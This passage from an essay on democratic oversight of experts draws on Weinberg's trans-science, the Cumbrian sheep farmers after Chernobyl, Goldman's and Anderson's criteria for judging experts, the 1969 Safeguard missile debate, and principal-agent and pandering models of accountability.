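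People also cannot ask about an option they do not know exists. Tizard could ask whether Britain's bombers would do more good against submarines because he knew what the aircraft and crews could do. A minister who had heard only about bombing Germany might have spent months asking good questions about that plan without asking whether the bombers should be used against submarines instead.

Christiano leaves it to experts to say which trade-offs society faces. Citizens can say how much safety they would give up for cheaper electricity only after someone has told them that the two conflict. An adviser who leaves out a design that is both safe and cheap therefore shapes citizens' choice of aims without mentioning values.

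### Questions that science cannot answer

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, wrote in the opening pages of "Science and Trans-Science" (1972) that it was too simple to let politicians set the ends and scientists supply the means. He argued that the two are hard to separate even when science gives a clear answer, and that sometimes it gives none. He called questions "trans-scientific" if they are factual in form and can be put to science, but science cannot answer them.

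One of Weinberg's examples was the effect of very low doses of radiation. High doses cause mutations in mice, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by half a per cent. He reported that detecting so small an increase directly, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 8 billion mice, so the effect of the dose is a question of fact that nobody can settle by running the experiment.

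Another of Weinberg's examples was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. To measure it directly, engineers would have to build about 1,000 reactors and watch them for 10,000 years. They rely instead on probabilistic risk assessments like the one for the Kemmerer plant. They can test a pump or a valve thousands of times, but not the overall accident probability that the assessment produces. Weinberg's examples also included engineering judgement and the social sciences, according to *Alvin M. Weinberg* (2010), a short summary of the paper.

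The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe what Weinberg called the regulator's dilemma, in which the law requires agencies to control a hazard even when science cannot supply the facts. In 1978, Weinberg and his colleague Howard Adler suggested that if people have always lived with some natural exposure, such as cosmic radiation, regulators should not worry about an artificial exposure that is small by comparison. The rule is sensible and easy to apply, but someone can object to a company adding even a small risk to the natural ones without making a scientific error.

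Trans-scientific questions weaken the evaluation argument in one respect, since they have no settled technical answer for laypeople to misunderstand. The philosopher Peter, in *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?*, argues that the case for democracy is strong when even the experts disagree about the right decision, because there is nobody to turn to for advice. She also thinks that when there is real expertise and an authority people can trust to act on it, higher stakes weaken the case for democracy. The strength of that case therefore depends heavily on whether a question is trans-scientific, and laypeople will rarely be able to tell. For example, it takes a statistician to work out that an experiment needs 8 billion mice. Weinberg therefore thought that scientists had a duty to say where their science stopped.

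He had also seen public questioning change a technology. The Scientist quotes his complaint that each unlikely accident came to seem more plausible once people discussed it in public, so that American reactors ended up "loaded down with safety system after safety system". He still praised the country's habit of open debate. The people who raised those accidents only had to keep asking what would happen, without calculating how likely the accidents were.

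### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto British uplands, including the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the hill farmers whose sheep grazed there, and his study is the standard case against sharply separating lay questions from expert answers. Wynne tells the story mostly from the farmers' side in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*. Anne Nisbet, a radiation scientist who worked with the farmers in the 1990s, adds figures and later events in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (2026).

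Ministers first said the fallout posed no risk to health. On 13 May, officials found lamb containing 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram, above the British limit of 1,000. On 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected parts of Cumbria and Wales for three weeks. Scotland followed, and restrictions soon covered more than 4 million sheep across the United Kingdom, about a fifth of the national flock.

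The three-week ban was based on a reasonable calculation. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, and the amount in their meat halves about every 12 days, so a lamb that started at 1,500 becquerels would fall to about 450 in three weeks. But that holds only if the lamb stops eating caesium. The scientists assumed it would, because earlier research on lowland soils had shown that clay binds caesium and keeps it out of new grass. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass took it up and the lambs ate it again. In late July the government made the ban indefinite. It lifted the last restrictions on 1 June 2012, after 26 years.

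The farmers knew things that the officials' plans depended on. Scientists advised them to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley pastures for longer, but hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said it would be "reduced to a desert in days". Another heard an official suggest the sheep could eat straw, which he had never known a sheep to touch. The scientists also tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would clean the pasture. They spread different amounts on fenced plots and compared the sheep in each. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, but later abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

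The farmers were correcting the experts on means, which Christiano leaves to specialists, and not on values. Their losses were heavy partly because they followed the official advice. Those who waited to sell found that the contamination had not fallen, and some then missed the deadline for compensation.

The farmers also asked, reasonably, where the caesium had come from. Many suspected Sellafield, a large nuclear site on the coast below the hills, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists replied that it came from Chernobyl, citing the ratio of two forms of caesium, which was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in typical material from Sellafield. The farmers asked for measurements taken in the hills before 1986, but the ministry sent figures from after the accident and then figures from the coast. Officials later admitted that only about half of the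 caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire, so both the farmers who blamed Sellafield for everything and the scientists who cleared it completely were wrong.

The official answer also involved values. The limit of 1,000 becquerels decided which lambs counted as safe, and for two decades nobody in government seriously reconsidered it. The Food Standards Agency, which had taken over responsibility for food safety, eventually looked instead at how much radiation a person who ate a lot of this lamb would receive. It estimated between 0.05 and 0.21 millisieverts a year, well below the reference level of 1 millisievert, and decided that the restrictions were no longer proportionate to so small a risk. Whether so small a dose harms anyone is one of Weinberg's trans-scientific questions. The 150-millirem dose that he said would take 8 billion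 mice to test equals 1.5 millisieverts, about seven times the agency's highest estimate.

### What the farmers' case does not show

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans objected in 2002 that Wynne's farmers were experts in hill farming without certificates, not laypeople. On this reading, the case shows that officials should have listened to two groups of experts instead of one, but it gives no reason to think that a shopkeeper in London could have improved the bentonite trial. The objection is persuasive because the farmers had more of the training needed for decisions about sheep than anyone in the ministry.

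Wynne's own evidence also shows the limits of the farmers' knowledge. They did not discover that caesium stays mobile in peat, and several told him they could not argue with scientists about the science. Some ecologists said afterwards that they had warned the government the contamination would last, and that the physicists who dominated its advisory system had ignored them. If they were right, the failure was partly a disagreement among experts that no farmer could have settled. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review in Times Higher Education, found little to celebrate in a later book modelled on Wynne's study. The people interviewed for the book had great difficulty with the science and rarely knew where to find reliable information.

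Later events support a more modest reading. In 1997 Nisbet and her colleagues took a list of alternatives to the farmers and other interested groups. One was a large pill containing Prussian Blue, a pigment that reduces how much caesium a sheep's gut absorbs. Farmers who had never heard of Prussian Blue could not have asked for it. But once the groups heard the options, they could identify problems with them, and they rejected many because of cost, harm to protected landscapes or damage to upland lamb's reputation as a natural product. Nisbet helped run the process she described, so her account of how well it went may be generous. Even so, neither Dewey's shoemaker analogy nor Christiano's driver analogy quite fits this exchange, in which the scientists supplied options and the farmers supplied both values and facts.

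### How much of the division survives

Christiano can accept much of this. He already expects citizens to help set the aims of research and to point out where their experience contradicts a theory, and he would count the farmers' warnings as an anomaly that should make scientists reconsider. He can also argue that inductive risk strengthens his position on aims. If a pathologist classifying borderline slides has to choose which error is worse, and nobody has public authority as a moral expert, then the pathologist should disclose that choice instead of making it quietly for everyone.

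The German philosopher Gregor Betz defended the older ideal more directly in 2013. He argued that scientists can avoid most contested value judgements by hedging their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt. An expert who cannot defend an estimate of 1 per cent might say that the risk lies between 0.05 and 5 per cent. In the earlier example, that range is enough for the person whose limit is 9 per cent to release the technology, but it doesn't help the person whose limit is 0.1 per cent, because the risk could be above or below that limit. Hedging keeps the expert's values out but leaves the most cautious people without an answer, and when a technology is dangerous, they are often the people who most need one.

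Citizens therefore keep their authority over trade-offs, but they cannot exercise it by stating their aims at the start and leaving the rest to specialists. They need to hear about the options before they settle on aims, and about the experts' judgement calls before they accept an answer. The third premise overstates laypeople's ability to ask questions unaided. It also overgeneralises about the answers, since many technical answers include a value judgement that laypeople are entitled to assess.

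The NRC's commissioners could have asked the staff what probability of a serious sodium fire would lead the staff to recommend refusing the Kemmerer permit. Residents could have judged whether that figure was too high without learning any chemistry, but they would still have had to take the staff's word that the plant's risk was below it.

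## How a layperson can judge which expert to believe

According to premise 2 of the evaluation argument, the residents of Kemmerer could not judge the NRC staff's answers without evaluating the technical reasons for them. In everyday life, people judge the expert instead. A patient who knows no anatomy can ask how many times a surgeon has done an operation and what other doctors think of her. This is called second-order assessment. If laypeople can do it well enough, premise 2 is false.

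Plato raised the problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a fake one. In 1985, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson who relies on an expert must do so blindly. Alvin Goldman disputed that conclusion in *Experts* (2001). He imagined a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion of her own to check them against. She lacks the experts' reasons, but she may still have grounds to think one has better reasons than the other. Goldman suggested five possible sources of such grounds: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

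### Goldman's five sources of evidence

A layperson won't understand most of what two experts say in a debate, but she may notice that one answers every objection while the other often doesn't. Goldman considers this a sign that the first expert knows more, though not a conclusive one. He is more doubtful about speed and polish, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. An expert may also hesitate because he sees how hard the question is.

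She can also ask what other experts think, and look at credentials. Goldman treats credentials as another kind of agreement among experts, since examiners award a degree when a candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A degree is therefore weak evidence of expertise if the field itself is unreliable. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, whom Goldman cites, argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but that their expertise was very doubtful.

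Financial interests are often easier to check. Goldman reports a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A patient can find out who paid for a study without understanding it. But she can't tell from this gap which studies are wrong, and in many disputes both experts have something to gain. A bias that a whole field shares is even harder to detect, as when researchers who all need funding get used to exaggerating the strength of their results to outsiders.

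Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. He argues that a layperson can often check them without having the expert's knowledge, because time often reveals the right answers to the expert's earlier questions. In 2000 only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. An expert who is repeatedly right about questions with thousands of possible answers is probably not guessing. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon proved their expertise to people who could not have followed their calculations. Laypeople can then extend some trust to the people whom proven experts train or recommend.

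Experts' track records are hard to find during a dispute, and jurors cannot look for them outside the courtroom. A good record on one kind of question may also be weak evidence of skill on another. For example, an engineer who has correctly predicted a hundred pump failures has not shown that she can predict a meltdown.

### When a second opinion counts

Agreement among experts is persuasive only if they did not all get their opinion from the same source. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change someone's degree of belief.

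Suppose a layperson thinks a reactor design is as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the odds that it is safe are 1 to 1. An expert who is right 80 per cent of the time tells her it is safe. This expert would call a safe design safe 80 per cent of the time and an unsafe design safe 20 per cent of the time. The expert's endorsement therefore multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent.

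The effect of a second endorsement depends on how often the second expert would agree with the first when she is right, and how often when she is wrong:

new odds = old odds × P(second agrees, if the first is right) / P(second agrees, if the first is wrong)

If the second expert is equally reliable and reaches his opinion independently, the fraction is again 80/20, and the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. If he repeats whatever the first expert says, he agrees whether the first is right or wrong, so the fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 80 per cent, however many others do the same.

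Many experts partly copy others and partly investigate for themselves. If the second expert copies the first expert half the time and investigates the other half, he will agree with her 90 per cent of the time when she is right and 60 per cent of the time when she is wrong. His agreement multiplies the odds that she is right by 1.5, which raises the probability to about 86 per cent.

A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. Suppose that ten experts call the design safe because they all follow one leader, while two others investigate separately and call it unsafe. If the leader and the two dissenters are each right 80 per cent of the time, the odds that the design is safe are 4 to 16, or 1 to 4, so it is probably unsafe.

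A second expert's agreement can add evidence even without a new experiment, if he checks the first expert's reasoning and finds no flaws. The advisory committee's support for the Kemmerer permit added evidence in this way if the committee would have objected to a faulty staff review, but outsiders can rarely estimate how likely that was. Goldman also warns that experts in one field often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same few people, so they may share a mistake even if none of them deliberately copied another.

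### Anderson's test

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) turns this kind of assessment into a procedure that anyone with a high-school education and a web browser could follow. She gives criteria for judging experts on three counts, and further criteria for judging whether the trustworthy experts agree.

She assesses **expertise** by ranking people from laypeople at the bottom, through science graduates and researchers in other fields, to the leaders of the field in question. Their testimony gains the most weight once they regularly publish peer-reviewed research in that field. She assesses **honesty** by looking for conflicts of interest, past fraud, misleading statistics or quotations, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

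Anderson's third criterion is **responsibility** to other experts, which means sharing data, submitting work to peer review and responding when someone refutes it. She imagines a man who denies evolution and claims that no fossils show one species turning into another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that lead from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The man repeats that there are no such fossils. A layperson who has never heard of any of these animals can see that he hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

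Laypeople can check for a consensus in reviews of the published research, surveys of qualified experts and reports by bodies such as national academies. Anderson advises them to suspend judgement until a consensus forms, and then to accept it even if a few scientists dissent.

She tried the test on climate change in April 2010, using Wikipedia and other pages near the top of a Google search. She found a review of scientific papers, of which 75 per cent endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, 25 per cent took no position and none rejected it. In a survey of climatologists actively publishing on climate change, 97 per cent agreed that human activity contributed significantly.

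Anderson could also use the same pages to discount the Oregon Petition, which rejected the consensus, without knowing any atmospheric physics. More than 31,000 people had signed it. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science, it found one active researcher and six people who said they would no longer sign.

### Why the public disagreed anyway

Anderson reports that the share of Americans who believed most scientists thought warming was occurring fell from 65 per cent in 2006 to 50 per cent in 2010, while the scientists grew more confident. If the test is so easy, most people should have reached the same conclusion.

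She blames the news media in part. Nearly 60 per cent of climate articles in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* suggested that scientists were unsure whether warming was happening or what caused it, compared with 9 per cent in newspapers from New Zealand and Finland. Reporters who gave both sides equal space made scientists seem evenly divided when only a handful dissented. Americans were also increasingly living among people who shared their politics and heard fewer opposing views.

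Her third explanation is the most damaging to second-order assessment. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues showed people photographs of supposed climate experts with excellent academic credentials, and varied what each expert said. When the expert called global warming a high risk, 89 per cent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values considered him trustworthy and knowledgeable, but only 23 per cent of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the expert called the risk low, the figures were 51 and 86 per cent. Both groups saw the same credentials but judged the expert's expertise by his conclusion.

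People who first decide which conclusion they like and then look for experts who share it reverse the order that Goldman and Anderson recommend. They will find plenty of credentialed experts who agree with them, and may sincerely believe that they are deferring to science. Anderson thinks people would listen more openly to scientists who share their background, and to proposals that respect their values. She admits that psychologists have been better at identifying these biases than at testing ways to overcome them.

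How well the test works also depends on the field. Climate science has thousands of researchers in many countries who publish openly and gain by correcting one another. Few outsiders can examine nuclear targeting, and the government that pays for the research decides who may read it. AI safety is a younger field whose experts disagree about the basic risks and often work for the companies they assess. Anderson's ranking could also have misled officials in Cumbria, since the hill farmers who predicted that the bentonite trial would fail would have ranked lowest. She accepts that laypeople sometimes have relevant knowledge, but her ranking doesn't account for it.

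The philosopher Michael Fuerstein put a related objection to Anderson. He said that anyone who searches for the truth about supply-side economics finds confusing jargon and no clear reports of a consensus. Anderson replied that knowledgeable citizens have failed the public if they don't say plainly that the experts disagree. That would tell people when to suspend judgement, but it wouldn't help them decide anything in the meantime. A paper from the Reuters Institute (2026) calls for a new approach to trust when experts conflict, and discusses where a "consensus model" fails. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It agrees with Goldman that laypeople have little hope of settling a technical dispute for themselves, but doubts that judging the experts will reliably lead them to a better justified view. That seems too pessimistic about climate change, where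 Anderson found what she needed in a few clicks, but it is more plausible about a small field in which every expert has already taken a side.

### The missile defence dispute of 1969

In 1969 American senators had to decide whether to support Safeguard, President Nixon's proposed system of interceptor missiles to protect the country's Minuteman nuclear missiles from a Soviet first strike. It used essentially the same weapons as Sentinel, which President Johnson's administration had announced two years earlier as a defence against China. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who sympathised with Safeguard's opponents, wrote in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (1972) that none of the experts was neutral by the time the Senate had to decide. In August Nixon won the critical vote by 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking a tie.

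Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who supported the system, calculated that only about 5 per cent of the Minuteman missiles would survive an attack by the Soviet Union's large SS-9 missiles. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist who opposed it, put the figure at about 25 per cent. Doty thought that the calculation needed only high-school mathematics and that the two men would have agreed if they had started from the same assumptions.

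A simplified example with some invented figures shows how much one assumption can matter. Suppose 500 Soviet missiles, each carrying three warheads, attack 1,000 silos. One missile in five fails, and each warhead that arrives has a 95 per cent chance of destroying its silo.

- If the attackers cannot replace the failures, each warhead has a 76 per cent chance of success (0.8 × 0.95). They can aim two warheads at 500 of the silos and one at the rest. About 29 of the first 500 American missiles survive, and 120 of the others, or 15 per cent of the whole force.
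- If the attackers can instantly give a failed missile's targets to another missile, they have 1,200 working warheads. They can hit every silo once and 200 of them twice. About 40 American missiles survive, or 4 per cent.

Wohlstetter assumed that the Soviet Union could retarget its missiles in this way, and told the Senate the methods were well known. Rathjens replied that he knew of no reason to think either country used them. Doty sided with Rathjens because the attackers would have had to choose reserve missiles and change their instructions within seconds. Like Churchill with Lindemann's estimate, a senator could have checked the multiplication in both calculations without learning which assumption was right.

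The two sides also focused on different questions. Supporters mainly argued that the Minuteman missiles were in danger. Opponents accepted that the missiles might eventually be in danger, but argued that bombers and submarines would survive to retaliate and that Safeguard would not protect the missiles anyway. According to Doty, Safeguard would make a real difference only if the Soviet Union attacked with about 500 SS-9s. With far fewer, enough Minuteman missiles would survive without Safeguard, and with more, the attack would overwhelm it. Even if Wohlstetter was right about the danger, it didn't follow that the Senate should pay for Safeguard.

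### The society that judged the experts

Wohlstetter accused his opponents of professional misconduct and asked the Operations Research Society of America, of which he was a member, to investigate. Operations research applies mathematical analysis to practical decisions, so the society's specialists seemed well placed to check the calculations. Their report appeared in September 1971 and, according to Eggert (1971) in *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation*, called the opponents' testimony "inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error". Rathjens and two other opponents, the physicist Steven Weinberg and the MIT president Jerome Wiesner, called the inquiry outrageous in a 26-page reply.

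The committee had found some small errors in Rathjens's work, but Doty thought the committee applied a double standard. It let Wohlstetter assume that the Soviet Union could retarget its missiles because he had not claimed that the Soviets could do so yet. When the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky doubted that submarines could pin down the American missiles during an attack, the committee said he would have to show that every reasonable tactic for doing so would fail.

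The society's members disagreed as well. Five of the 12 people on its council objected to the inquiry, and its journal printed 19 letters under the title *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). One member, Douglas Brooks, complained that the committee had focused on missile survival and neglected the purpose of calculating it, which was to decide how much extra protection the missiles needed. Leslie Edie, the society's vice-president, answered that the committee knew its subject was narrow and could not have managed a wider one. He also defended its right to criticise outsiders, arguing that astronomers need not wait for a crank to join their society before correcting him. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had advised the government on defence, objected that the society had acted like a court without setting any rules or protecting the people it judged.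 Panofsky heard about the investigation only when he received the report.

Goldman would call the committee members meta-experts, people whose judgement of other experts a layperson can use. But their report did little to help anyone who was undecided, because reactions to it mostly followed people's existing views on missile defence. Among the people Doty knew who understood the technical questions, every opponent of missile defence criticised the report, and all but one of the supporters favoured it.

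### What a senator could have told

Goldman's sources would have given a senator in August 1969 some useful evidence, but more about whether Safeguard would work than about how many missiles would survive without it.

The hearings offered the best evidence from argument. In *Advice and Dissent*, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel describe how Senator William Fulbright asked the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, to name independent scientists who favoured the system and were not working for the Pentagon or its contractors. Laird later supplied eight names, and a Senate subcommittee invited four of them. One declined because his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified". The other three supported Safeguard but did not try to rebut its critics' technical objections. A senator with no scientific training could have noticed that these objections went unanswered, just as Anderson's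 layperson notices that nobody has answered the palaeontologist.

Fulbright was also asking about interests. The Pentagon had a programme to defend, and Doty adds that missile defence was the army's only role in the new field of space. The critics had less money at stake, but some had opposed missile defence for years and would have found it embarrassing to change their minds.

Credentials could not settle much, because there were Nobel laureates on both sides, but the opponents had greater numbers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), which took their side, reported that they included most of the senior scientists with government experience of weapons, among them four former presidential science advisers. These advisers had served presidents from both parties, so they were not just repeating one administration's view.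 But many of the opponents had sat on the same committees, and a senator could not tell how far they had persuaded one another.

Senators also had to be careful about second-hand reports of what experts thought. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, cited a secret committee report as saying that the equipment would do what the department wanted. Sidney Drell, who had served on the committee, said it had not made the recommendations Foster attributed to it. Foster also told senators that he had discussed Safeguard with the president's science advisers before the decision, but Garwin wrote in his letter to the society's journal that Foster first brought it to them three days after Nixon announced it. Anyone who could obtain the dates could have checked Foster's claim.

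Track records, the source that Goldman valued most, were almost useless. No country had fought a nuclear war with missiles, and Doty pointed out that analysts therefore had to use assumptions where wartime analysts had used data from real battles. In 1972 the Federation of American Scientists claimed that the Soviet threat the administration had predicted was receding. Even if this partisan assessment was right, it came almost three years after the vote.

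A careful senator could therefore have concluded that Safeguard's supporters had not shown it would work, without deciding whether 5 or 25 per cent was the right figure. That would have been a good reason to vote against the system, though not a decisive one. The administration also wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip in arms talks with the Soviet Union, and a senator could judge the value of that as well as most physicists. Premise 2 is too strong, because laypeople can sometimes find a serious weakness in a technical case by watching how experts treat one another's objections. To do this, they depend on hearings where experts have to answer those objections in public, and even then they may be unable to tell which side has its facts right.

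Doty suggested that congressional committees hire small, balanced groups of technical consultants at the start of each two-year session. The consultants would question witnesses, ask for written answers and summarise the evidence, and would agree not to campaign on the subject. Legislators would still have to use Goldman's sources to choose the consultants, but could do so before a dispute had forced every expert to take a side.

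## Controlling experts through incentives instead of evaluation

Besides judging the expert, laypeople can get around premise 2 of the evaluation argument by arranging rewards and penalties so that experts benefit only when they decide well. For example, a homeowner can withhold the last payment until the pipe stops leaking, which gives the plumber a reason to be careful and doesn't require the homeowner to assess the plumbing.

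Economists study such arrangements with the same principal-agent model that political scientists apply to the chain from voter to specialist. The principal cannot see everything, which causes two problems. *Hidden action*, or moral hazard, means that the agent can cut corners unobserved. *Hidden knowledge* means that the agent knows something the principal needs to know, such as his own ability. It can lead to adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people the principal least wants. Magazinnik illustrates both problems with insurance in the MIT lecture notes *Introduction to the American Political Process*. People may drive recklessly once insured, and smokers have more reason than others to buy health insurance.

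A bonus can solve the problem of hidden action. Suppose a contractor can install a pump carefully or carelessly. Care costs him $10,000 in extra labour and raises the chance from 70 to 95 per cent that the pump will last a year. If the owner pays a bonus B for a pump that lasts, care raises the contractor's expected bonus by 0.25 × B, so he will take care if B is more than $40,000. The bonus also helps with hidden knowledge, because a contractor who knows that his pumps usually fail will look for work elsewhere.

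The owner needs a rough idea of what care costs and how much difference it makes, though she doesn't have to know how to install a pump. If she guesses too low, the bonus won't change anything, and if she guesses too high, she overpays.

### Patrols and alarms

Congress can penalize regulators by investigating them, cutting their budgets or changing their powers, though it does not pay them bonuses for safe reactors. To use these penalties sensibly, Congress has to find out when something has gone wrong. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, described two ways to do this. In a "police patrol", legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings. With "fire alarms", they give citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge an agency in court, then wait for complaints.

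McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms because the people who complain do most of the work of monitoring, and legislators can concentrate on problems their constituents care about and take credit for solving them. Congress may therefore control an agency that it seldom inspects. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, agrees that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, but he thinks Congress is poorly designed to provide it.

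The Kemmerer review had an alarm of this kind. The NRC let people apply to join the licensing case, but nobody applied. Perhaps nobody saw a serious fault, or nobody able to find one had the time and money to look. Alarms work best when the people at risk notice the harm early, as passengers notice late trains. A rancher near Kemmerer cannot notice a flaw in a sodium pump's design, so another specialist would have to raise the alarm.

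Agencies can also influence the procedures that are supposed to restrain them. Magazinnik summarises the political scientist Rachel Potter's objection that agencies often move first and write rules in ways that suit them. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, ran to more than 2,400 pages but did not specify whether insured women would have to pay towards contraception. The Department of Health and Human Services decided that in its own rule.

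### When an uninformed listener can believe a speaker

A senator who hears an alarm still has to decide whether to believe it, and the agency will usually deny that anything is wrong. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) described how some scholars assumed that experts would use their knowledge to mislead legislators, and concluded that delegating a decision meant abdicating it. Others assumed that oversight would prevent this.

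In 1998 the political scientists Lupia and McCubbins set out the conditions under which someone can learn from a better-informed speaker. *The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia, 2004), which presents their models, starts with John Adams's complaint that the people are "no keepers at all" of their own liberties. Lupia and McCubbins replied that people can make reasoned choices with little information if they know whom to believe. The speaker must know the answer, and the listener must have reason to think that the speaker gains by telling the truth.

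Shared interests are the simplest grounds for trusting an expert. A passenger can trust a pilot's warning about the weather because both are on the plane. When interests conflict, Lupia and McCubbins argued, three other things can take their place: a penalty for lying, a chance that someone will check the statement, and the need to spend money or effort to speak. A group that spends $50,000 on lawyers to contest a permit shows that it takes the matter seriously, though it may still be wrong.

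Penalties and verification work together. Suppose that a company would gain G from a false safety claim. Somebody discovers the lie with probability r, in which case the company loses the gain and pays a fine F. Lying is profitable on average only if:

(1 − r) × G > r × F

If a company would gain $10 million from an undetected lie and has an even chance of being caught, any fine above $10 million deters it from lying. If the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, the fine has to exceed $90 million, and at 1 per cent it has to exceed $990 million, which would bankrupt many companies before they paid it. A senator who knows the fine and the chance of discovery can decide how far to trust the company without knowing any engineering.

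These conditions protect listeners from liars, but not from experts who are sincerely mistaken. Lindemann wanted Britain to win the war as much as Churchill did, and a penalty for lying would not have corrected an estimate that he believed. Verification would have helped, but most of the evidence about what the bombs had destroyed came after the decision. Verifying a technical claim also usually requires another expert.

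### Rewards for the popular choice

A forum that cannot tell right decisions from wrong ones can still reward and penalise experts, but doing so may make the decisions worse. In 2001 the political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modelled an elected executive who knows more than the voters and wants to keep her job, while the voters try to judge whether she is competent. If she chooses the policy they already favour, they have little reason to doubt her, but an unpopular policy looks like a mistake unless its results prove it right before the election. Stanford's business school calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof" (Stanford GSB, 2011). An executive who expects voters to learn nothing before the election may therefore choose the popular policy even if she believes it is wrong, which political scientists call pandering.

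A politician seeking re-election will not always pander to voters. If voters are likely to see the results of a decision before the election, an unpopular but correct choice can improve her chances. She also has less reason to pander when she is almost certain to win or lose. Newswise reports a study in which Canes-Wrone and Shotts found that American presidents followed public opinion most closely when re-election was near. They also found that presidents whose approval ratings were far above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions.

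In a simplified example, an expert runs a safety agency and knows that the unpopular option is right. The forum learns the truth with probability q, in which case it keeps her in office only if she chose the right option. Otherwise, it keeps her only if she chose the popular one. Making the right decision is worth v to her, and keeping her office is worth w.

If she chooses rightly, she gets v, and she keeps her office only if the truth comes out, so her expected payoff is v + q × w. If she does the popular thing, she keeps her office only if the truth stays hidden, which gives her (1 − q) × w. She therefore chooses rightly only when v + q × w is greater than (1 − q) × w, or:

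v / w > 1 − 2q

| Chance that the forum learns the truth (q) | How much she must value the right decision, as a share of her office |
|---|---|
| 1% | more than 98% |
| 10% | more than 80% |
| 25% | more than 50% |
| 40% | more than 20% |
| 60% | any amount |

Once q is above 50 per cent, even an expert who cares very little about being right will make the right decision, because doing so is more likely to save her job than to lose it. When q is 1 per cent, an expert will make the right decision only if she cares almost as much about it as about her career.

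The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole derived the same threshold from a fuller model in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004). They compare elected officials ("politicians") with officials whom voters cannot remove ("judges"). In the model, some officials share the voters' aims and others want the opposite, and voters know only which option is more likely to be right.

Voters in this model have good reason to keep officials who choose the popular option and replace those who don't. Suppose that 60 per cent of officials share the voters' aims and that the popular option is right 70 per cent of the time. If all officials followed their own preferences, 78 per cent of those who chose the popular option would share the voters' aims, compared with 39 per cent of those who chose the unpopular one. But officials can anticipate how voters will respond, and if they want office badly enough, they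 will all choose the popular option. Voters then get the decision they would have made themselves, gain nothing from the officials' knowledge, and learn nothing about which officials share their aims.

Elections can also discipline bad officials. Suppose an official prefers the wrong option, and values getting it at 60 and keeping her office at 100. If voters remove her when they discover a wrong choice and keep her when they learn nothing, she will choose the right option as long as the chance of exposure is above 60 per cent. Her desire to stay in office serves the public when feedback is fast, but encourages her to pander when it is slow.

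Maskin and Tirole add that an official who may lose her job by acting on the facts has less reason to find them out and more reason to commission opinion polls. They conclude that unelected officials may be better placed to make technical decisions, especially when voters know little and feedback is slow, but that their discretion should be limited. They also argue that elected officials should make the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war, because an official who cares about her place in history is less likely to pander to voters on them.

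Decisions about dangerous technology are both technical and important, so the two recommendations conflict. The NRC follows the first. Voters cannot remove its commissioners, although they can remove the president who nominates them. Maskin and Tirole cite one piece of evidence that electing regulators makes a difference, which is that retail electricity prices are lower in American states that do so. The lower prices may simply benefit customers, or the regulators may be postponing costs that voters haven't noticed yet.

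The wish to please voters can also distort what politicians tell one another. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models politicians who each have private evidence and discuss it before choosing a policy together. Under certain conditions, they have an electoral incentive to misrepresent that evidence to persuade their colleagues to choose a popular option. *Information Revelation and Pandering in Elections* (2024) finds that candidates competing for office may instead exaggerate what they have privately learned, rather than repeat what voters believe. Suppose two candidates have separately found evidence that a risk is higher than voters thought. Their combined evidence is stronger than either candidate's own, so voters will tend to prefer whichever candidate proposes the larger change. Each candidate therefore has a reason to propose a larger change than her own evidence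 supports.

### Seeing what experts do, or what comes of it

The economist Andrea Prat argued in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2004) that whether more information helps a forum prevent pandering depends on the kind of information. Prat distinguishes information about the consequences of an expert's action from information about the action itself.

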